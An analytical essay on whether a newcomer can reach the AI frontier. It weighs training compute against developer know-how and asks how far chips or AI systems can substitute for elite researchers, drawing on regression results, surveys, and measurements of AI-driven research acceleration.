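The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. Log-odds suit test scores because they rise without limit as a score approaches 100%.

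| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) | The gain from more training compute, for the same developer and period |
| Period | Progress that all developers share, relative to October 2022 to September 2023 |
| Developer | How much better a company's models do than those of small developers, at equal compute and in the same period |
| Remainder | Whatever sets one model apart from the same developer's other models |

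Take a model that scores 50%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to its log-odds, and converting back gives

1 / (1 + e^−0.79) ≈ 69%.

If the developer instead becomes 2.3 times as efficient, the advantage the regression estimates for DeepSeek over small developers, its score rises to only 57%. The logarithm of 2.3 is 0.36, and 0.36 × 0.79 is 0.28. To reach 69%, the developer would still need 4.3 times as much compute. The gains also shrink near the top of the scale, where ten times the compute raises a score from 80% to 90%.

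The reverse conversion turns the period effect for July 2024 to March 2025, which is 0.692, into a compute multiple of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute as an otherwise similar developer in the last period to get the same score.

### Compute at the frontier

The 80–90% figure comes from splitting up the scores of the best models in the data. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a normalized score of 30.2%, and the best in the last period was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, by LifeArchitect's estimate.

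| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |
| Total (parts do not add up exactly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

On these numbers, the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The negative remainder means GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead in AI without better access to compute.

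They express the same result as a share of each model's performance, with compute accounting for 77% in Llama 2 70B and 88% in GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both numbers with a starting point of about 10¹⁸ operations, but starting from 10²¹ would give 62% and 84%. The breakdown in log-odds doesn't depend on a starting point, so it is the better evidence.

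But the breakdown depends on the two models it compares. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Llama 2 70B was well behind the frontier of its time. Starting from GPT-4 would have reduced both the rise in scores and the growth in compute. GPT-4.5's training compute is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the figure. If the true figure was a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the total.

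Because these estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model, with a score of 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5 to a rise of 1.8, as calculated from the two scores. (The published total for this comparison, 2.5, matches neither the scores nor the sum of the parts.) The compute figure for V3 is almost certainly wrong, which undermines this apparent confirmation that compute dominates. The figure is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is what the formula gives for all of V3's parameters. Counting only the 37 billion that V3 uses for each token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, 18 times less.

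With that figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, this explains about 0.5 of the 1.8, and better methods and data must account for the rest. The split is approximate, because correcting the data would also change the coefficients somewhat. Still, once V3's compute is corrected, the check is evidence against the main result it should have supported.

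Compute also seems to matter less among large models. When Mertens and colleagues analyzed only the 61 largest models from the ten major developers, the coefficient on compute fell from 0.79 to 0.47. With a coefficient of 0.47, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 61%. Among the 61 smaller models from the same companies, the coefficient was 1.10, so the same increase in compute would raise that score to 75%.

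### Differences between developers

Across the full sample, differences in compute explain 32% of the differences in scores. Developer effects explain 14–18% in the paper's headline estimate and up to 34% in some subsamples. These shares are lower than the 80–90% figure because they describe differences among models that are mostly far from the frontier.

The next table converts each developer effect into an equivalent amount of compute. The last column shows each company's expected score with the same compute that gives a small developer 50%.

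| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Equivalent compute | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 times | 80% |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5 times | 80% |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 times | 74% |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 times | 71% |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 times | 69% |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 times | 68% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 times | 66% |
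| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 times | 65% |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 times | 63% |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 times | 57% |

This would be a very odd ranking of how good each company's researchers were. Microsoft comes out 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but in August 2025 Microsoft's own language model ranked below DeepSeek's in user ratings. One reason is that Microsoft's advantage lies in small models, and among larger ones it is only 1.3 times as efficient. The error in V3's compute also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.

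The estimates for the companies at the frontier are too imprecise to use. The standard error for OpenAI is nearly as large as the estimated effect, so a 95% confidence interval for its compute factor runs from 0.2 to about 550. The results for xAI and Anthropic are similar. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers isn't statistically significant either. The regression gives good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but it can't show whether the leading ones have a secret that others lack.

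Know-how has a clearer effect below the frontier. In early 2023 the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on the test needed about 10²³·¹ operations. By the end of the period Nvidia had reached the same score with 10²¹·⁴, 50 times fewer. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this saving. With small developers included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold. So a company that only needs to match older models can save a lot of compute by using current methods.

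Efficiency also varies widely within a company. After allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a mathematics test the gap was 186-fold. Some of this comes from training for particular tasks, and some must be error, since a mistake like the one for V3 changes a model's apparent efficiency by a factor of 18. But even a much smaller spread would mean that good staff do not guarantee an efficient model. This fits Meta's later experience, as it reported a tenfold gain between Llama 4 and Muse Spark after changing its methods as well as its team.

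### Why a developer effect is not a measure of talent

A developer effect includes everything that makes a company's models score higher for a given amount of compute. Mertens and colleagues mention better datasets, fine-tuning, engineering, and distillation, which transfers abilities from a teacher model. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, so much of its high efficiency could come from OpenAI's work.

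Better data alone can make training much more compute-efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public datasets with each year's public model designs and training methods, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better designs and methods improved it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from one without the other.

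Elite researchers may have invented some of the filtering methods behind the better datasets, but much of this work is the patient testing that Interconnects said too few people were willing to do. The result may not hold for large models, which can tolerate more low-quality text. Patel and Han also point out that new designs were often valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, a benefit they couldn't measure with their small models.

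The regression may also overstate the effect of compute, because good teams attract compute, as the founders of Thinking Machines did, and companies presumably assign their best people to their largest runs. The regression removes any advantage that a company has throughout the period, but not one that grows with its compute. If, to take a made-up example, every tenfold increase in compute came with a better team that added 0.2 to the log-odds, compute itself would account for only 0.59 of the estimated 0.79. Ten times the compute without the better team would then raise a score from 50% to 64%, not 69%.

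The regression also leaves out experimental compute, because it counts the operations that went into a released model but not the trial runs before it. A company that ran thousands of experiments to find an efficient method would appear to have superior know-how, even if it got that know-how by spending more on chips. V3, for example, benefited from the experiments behind V2.

### Anthropic's opposite account

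In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave unusually detailed data on the company's progress by publishing its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this count includes post-training.

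If the estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5 is right, Anthropic later built much stronger models with less than a fortieth of GPT-4.5's compute. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. If outsiders also overestimated the compute behind OpenAI's models, the gap between GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's later models was smaller, but compute also played a smaller role in the MIT results.

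"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, with Fable 5 at perhaps three times that amount. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the statement. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10²⁵. But the company knows how much compute its models took to train, and the published losses and scores support the claim that training compute is now a poor guide to capability.

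These are some of the figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, so losses can be compared only within a company. OpenAI's o3 was hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting text but scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, the best model in the MIT data, had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3.

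Pretraining has improved quickly too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better methods or more compute can lower loss, so this acceleration doesn't show which was responsible. Capability scores have accelerated much less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

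### How far the two accounts agree

Much of the difference comes from what each account includes. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use to answer. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. Their data also end in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming standard. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

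Compute's share of progress also depends on how much training runs grow. A factor that grows 5,000-fold will explain more than one that grows 7.5-fold, regardless of which is more useful per unit. On a logarithmic scale, compute's 5,000-fold growth makes up 81% of the two gains combined. If training compute instead triples in a year while methods become six times as efficient, compute accounts for only 38%. If Anthropic kept most of its runs below 10²⁶ operations while its models improved, most of the improvement had to come from methods. Both accounts can therefore be right about their own periods.

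The sixfold gain in this example comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The paper places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model's score can come from whichever tests it took. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, models can then be compared even if they never took the same test. The method therefore covers a broader range of abilities than MMLU-Pro alone.

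The 7.5-fold gain in the MIT study is slower than sixfold a year. The midpoints of the study's first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain amounts to roughly 3.5-fold a year. At sixfold a year, it would have been 18-fold. But the 7.5-fold figure covers only progress that all developers shared. The study counted improvements at a single company in the developer effects or the remainder, while a broader estimate of algorithmic progress would include them.

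The result also changes a lot with the sample. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, the same calculation gives a 51-fold shared gain over the whole period, or about 11-fold a year. Among all 122 models from those developers, it gives only 2.2-fold over the same period. The MIT data are consistent with sixfold a year, which falls inside this range, but are too imprecise to confirm it.

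Some progress can't be divided neatly between compute and know-how. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), as described in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, argues that most of the apparent progress in pretraining came from a handful of algorithms whose benefits grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that saves about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A small developer could gain almost nothing from knowing about this design.

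The regression assumes that shared progress helps small and large runs by the same factor. When Mertens and colleagues relaxed this assumption, the coefficient on compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. New methods that favoured large runs would produce such a rise, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Anthropic's figures make the final training run look affordable for a newcomer. At V3's cost per operation, based on its $5.6 million total, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million, less than several start-ups have raised before releasing a model. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ operations, as AI makes research more productive.

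He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $170 million run would be less than 2% of that. Some of the rest went to serving customers, and Josh You doesn't say how much went to research, but Anthropic could clearly afford far more experiments than a newcomer that had raised just enough for the final run.

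Comparing Thinking Machines with Anthropic suggests how much those experiments may matter. Thinking Machines used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain Inkling, so the Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations had at most about nine times as much training compute. By the MIT regression, nine times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 68%. Thinking Machines could probably have paid for a run of that size, but it would also have needed Anthropic's methods to get the same model.

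## Whether compute or AI can stand in for researchers

A newcomer that lacks experienced researchers could use more chips instead, or have AI models do part of the research. If either approach works well, a shortage of people cannot keep a rich company out for long. Surveys and economic estimates don't settle how far chips can replace people, but the evidence on AI is better. By October 2026 the best public model designed small experiments more efficiently than human experts, although models were still weak at judging which problems and results matter. Most newcomers can rent that model too, so it reduces the leaders' advantage in people more than their advantage in chips.

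### What researchers said in 2022

In mid-2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States. It published the results in a 2023 report and a conference paper, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). According to the paper, the contact list held 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 3,894 people with technical AI jobs in industry. CSET received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from less than 2% of the list. Of those who finished, 274 worked at universities, 120 in industry and 14 in government.

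Respondents rated what had mattered to their most significant project of the past five years, chose a first use for a doubled project budget, and said what drives progress in AI as a whole:

| | People | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the project's success | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First use of a doubled budget | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |
| Strongly agreed that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
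| Strongly agreed that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

The 90% figure shows only that talent is necessary. The budget question is better evidence of which input is binding, because it asked respondents what they would add, but their answers also depend on what they already get for free. Among academics, 82% used chips at their own institution, often at no cost to the project. A new researcher's salary would usually have to come out of the budget, so a professor in that position would sensibly hire someone first.

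Respondents also reported that, over the past two years, they had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason, and such revisions were about as common as those due to a lack of people.

Heavy users of compute gave different answers. The more chip-hours people had used on their largest project, the more they worried that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions, and the more often they had changed their plans for lack of it. According to CSET, heavy users were also more likely to put extra money into compute first. Academics with very large projects worried most.

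### Why those answers say little about entry today

A company entering the frontier would be among the heaviest users of compute, and hardly anyone in the sample worked at that scale. The top group in the analysis starts at 50,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of what was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

Researchers also choose problems that fit their resources. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this will truthfully report that compute is no obstacle. A company that wants to reach the frontier cannot switch to a smaller problem, so it faces a limit that most respondents had avoided.

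The survey is also old, because CSET finished collecting answers four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, companies have bought far more chips and bid far more for researchers, so the answers might have shifted in either direction. Gelles and colleagues wrote that compute was holding back work on large general models, but only for a small minority of researchers. Their survey is good evidence about ordinary AI research in 2022. For frontier entry, the most relevant respondents are the heavy users of compute, who were the most likely to say they needed more chips.

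### How the elasticity of substitution works

Economists usually write the elasticity of substitution as σ. A common formula that holds it constant, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

output = (½ × researchers^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

A baseline developer's researchers, compute and output all equal 1. Another company has a quarter of the researchers and four times the compute. If σ is 2.58, ρ is about 0.61. Raising 0.25 and 4 to that power gives 0.43 and 2.34, which average 1.38, and raising 1.38 to the power 1/ρ gives an output of 1.7 times the baseline. The extra compute more than makes up for the missing researchers. If σ is 0, the inputs cannot replace each other at all, so output equals the smaller input, 0.25, and the extra compute adds nothing.

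The table adds two intermediate cases and a company that has the baseline number of researchers but only a tenth of the compute. The last column shows how many researchers that company would need to match the baseline developer.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with ¼ of the researchers and 4 times the compute | Output with the same researchers and 1/10 of the compute | Researchers needed to match the baseline with 1/10 of the compute |
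|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.70 | 0.46 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.18 | No number is enough |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | No number is enough |

Because the weights are equal, the last two columns also hold with researchers and compute swapped. A company with as many chips as the leader but a tenth of the researchers would need 2.5 times the leader's compute to catch up at an elasticity of 2.58, and could never catch up at 0.5. The elasticity therefore shows whether a newcomer can make up for a shortage of one input by buying more of the other, not which input it lacks.

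With an elasticity of 2.58, the formula implies that a company with no researchers at all could match the baseline with 3.1 times the compute, so it can only be right for moderate changes. It also counts all researchers as equal. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that models of this kind imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The scarcity claim is about people like Radford, and even a reliable elasticity for average staff would not show how easily compute could replace researchers like him.

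### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for frontier developers because it determines whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They report 27 observations, one per company per year, but those periods add up to only 25 company-years.

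The method rests on how companies react to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace staff with chips will buy many more chips per employee, and a company that cannot will change little. Whitfill and Wu therefore regressed compute per employee on the ratio of wages to compute prices, both in logarithms, and read the elasticity off the slope. They did this in two versions:

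| Version | What researchers work with | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Raw computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments | Experiments near the size of the newest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

An elasticity of 2.58 means that if wages double relative to compute prices, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. The experiments version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in this model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero implies that researchers and experiments can hardly replace each other.

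The versions differ because, relative to wages, compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Over the period, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute and a shrinking share to staff. Since each unit of compute became much cheaper, they must have bought a lot more of it, which suggests that compute replaces staff well. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies spent a larger share on experiments despite the higher price, which suggests that staff can't easily replace them.

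Which version is right depends on whether small experiments are good guides to large models. The Tülu 3 team found that they mostly were, and this favours the compute version. But some designs save almost nothing in small runs and a great deal in large ones. A developer has to try these at scale to find out, which favours the experiments version. So the true figure probably lies between the two and may vary with the kind of research.

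The data are too weak to narrow this down. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, so one of the two inputs in the experiments version never varies. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

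### Why the question is still open

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) called these findings "inconclusive". Whitfill and Wu, whose findings they are, are two of the paper's nine authors. Apart from the poor data, the paper says it is unclear whether developers need more experimental compute as their training runs grow, which is the point on which the two versions differ. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, instead of a third as much. An error of this size would not affect the regression if it stayed constant, because the regression uses only changes, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

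Cunningham and colleagues propose three ways to get better evidence. A developer could randomly vary the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute each team gets and compare the teams' progress, but this would be expensive. It could run the same experiment more cheaply with AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

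The survey would probably work better if it asked about larger changes. With equal weights, doubling only the number of researchers raises output to 1.47 times the baseline if the elasticity is 2.58, 1.41 times if it is 1 and 1.33 times if it is 0.5. Managers can hardly guess that precisely. Ten times the researchers would raise output to 4.6, 3.2 or 1.8 times the baseline, which would be much easier to tell apart.

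Developers' budgets also suggest how much additional researchers would contribute. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for its research, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so 10% more researchers would add only about 3% to a developer's research effort. But this rule assumes that the company can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage. If it cannot find more researchers, as the scarcity claim implies, an additional one would add more than the budget share indicates.

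### Anthropic's faster progress

Those estimates end in 2024, and AI models have since begun to do research work themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the effect at Anthropic, a leading developer. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company. METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

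METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

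METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but calls this estimate very uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

This bears on the elasticity. If researchers and experiments could not replace each other at all, extra AI labour would have been useless without extra experiments. A large speed-up from AI alone would therefore rule out the lowest estimates. But Anthropic probably increased its experimental compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. He uses a formula with an elasticity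 of 1:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. His correction is plausible, but he bases it on what Anthropic had reason to do rather than on a record of what it spent.

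Measures of individual productivity are in the same direction as METR's result but vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which technical workers reported to METR, and of about four times, which appears in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview. They find the size of these gains hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear.

### Can AI choose the experiments?

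Elite researchers are valuable more for knowing which experiments to run, a skill known in the field as research taste, than for writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this skill in AI models with eight new research problems, such as selecting pretraining data or training a small language model. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret their results. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing.

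The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for judging the models. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

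Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4 was 0.03 times as efficient as them. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the chip, and an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

Such efficiency helps a newcomer as much as extra chips would, because a team that finds the answer in half the computing time can run twice as many projects. But the runs in this test were very small. Training V3 took about 70,000 times as many chip-hours as one run. The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research seldom offers. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the sample was too small for the drop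 to be statistically significant. The experts were also not necessarily people who could lead a frontier project, so 2.3 is not a comparison with the scarcest researchers.

The models also improved more at matching the experts' scores quickly than at beating them. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. This pattern of improvement is more useful to a developer trying to catch up than to one trying to find something new.

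Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either; 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard one and 8% changed a known component. The lack of inventions may therefore be due more to the limit of 40 hours on one chip than to a weakness of AI.

### Where research judgement is still weak

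In the same test, however, people and models treated evidence differently. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. Mistaking random variation for an improvement wastes a few hours on a single chip, but it could cost millions of dollars in a large training run.

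Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it gave models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks, from graphic design to planning research projects, that require a model to gather context and use tools much as an employee would. In October the best two models met 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

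Epoch AI's staff study the AI industry and do not train frontier models, so this is indirect evidence. But Anthropic describes much the same division of labour in its own research. In *When AI builds itself*, it reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals. TasteVal did not measure skill at choosing goals, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems.

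AI has taken over part of what experienced researchers do, so a newcomer needs fewer people to write code, run experiments and choose which experiments to run next. It still needs someone to decide which problems are worth running on a large cluster and whether a result is good enough to build on. David Luan would trust fewer than 150 people with those decisions.

### What AI does for newcomers

Whether this helps entry depends on how much the leaders gain from the same tools. Take a leader whose staff are twice as good as a newcomer's at choosing experiments, and who has ten times the chips. The table shows the leader's total advantage in effective experiments, depending on who chooses them:

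| Who chooses the experiments | Advantage from better choices | Advantage in chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own staff | 2 times | 10 times | 20 times |
| The same public model at both companies | None | 10 times | 10 times |
| A public model at the newcomer, a private one three months ahead at the leader | 2 times | 10 times | 20 times |

With the same public model, the newcomer is no longer held back by its shortage of people, but it still has too few chips. The last row uses the trend from TasteVal, where three months are worth a factor of two, so a private model only three months ahead would restore the leader's whole advantage. The numbers are invented and the trend comes from small tasks, but the example shows that access to the newest models can matter as much as access to experienced people.

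The leading developers have unreleased models, including Anthropic models whose results METR has reviewed. A newcomer can use these models only once their developers choose to sell them, and some newcomers cannot buy them even then. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude in China. Companies shut out in this way have to rely on open models or get around the restrictions.

Running the models takes compute too. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, and its efficiency rose by 38% while the cost rose by 53%, although the efficiency gain was within the margin of error. If extra thinking does help, a leader with spare chips can use them to make better research decisions as well as to run more experiments. Outsiders can't tell how large this advantage is because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, there are no public data on how much compute developers use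 to run AI for research.

AI could also make the remaining human work more important. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and AI can do only some of them. With his elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, if AI did half of them in unlimited quantity and people concentrated on the rest, research output could rise to about six times what the people could achieve alone. Beyond that, more AI labour would add nothing, while doubling the number of researchers would double output. A newcomer with a tenth of the leader's researchers would produce only a tenth of the leader's output, however much AI both used.

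On this view, a shortage of researchers who can do what AI cannot would become more of a constraint until AI learns those tasks too. Compute would then determine almost everything. METR found no bottleneck, which suggests that Anthropic was not yet close to this limit in October 2026. But Anthropic employs many of these researchers, and a newcomer with only a handful would reach the limit sooner.

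How far the leaders can pull away depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, so the process was getting stronger but was not yet self-sustaining. In Tadepalli's simulations, which hold chips and staff fixed, the acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of cases. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the speed-up compounds, extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. A newcomer that started a year late would then have little chance of catching up.

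Even using the 9% figure, the eight-point gap of early 2026 would make a developer with the best closed models about twice as productive in research as one limited to open models. A newcomer that can rent the leaders' public models avoids most of this disadvantage.

The leaders also try to keep what they learn from the process to themselves. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks that knowing how to use AI in research is valuable, and that a newcomer would have to work it out or hire people who already know.

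The faster pace makes it harder for a newcomer to stay close to the frontier. A developer needs about three months to train a model with a rival's method. In that time, the frontier moves 3.5 points on the capabilities index at the earlier rate of 14 points a year, and seven points at twice that rate, so a newcomer that copies as promptly as before ends up twice as far behind. AI would have to halve the newcomer's three months to keep the gap the same, and part of that time is spent on a training run, whose length depends on chips.
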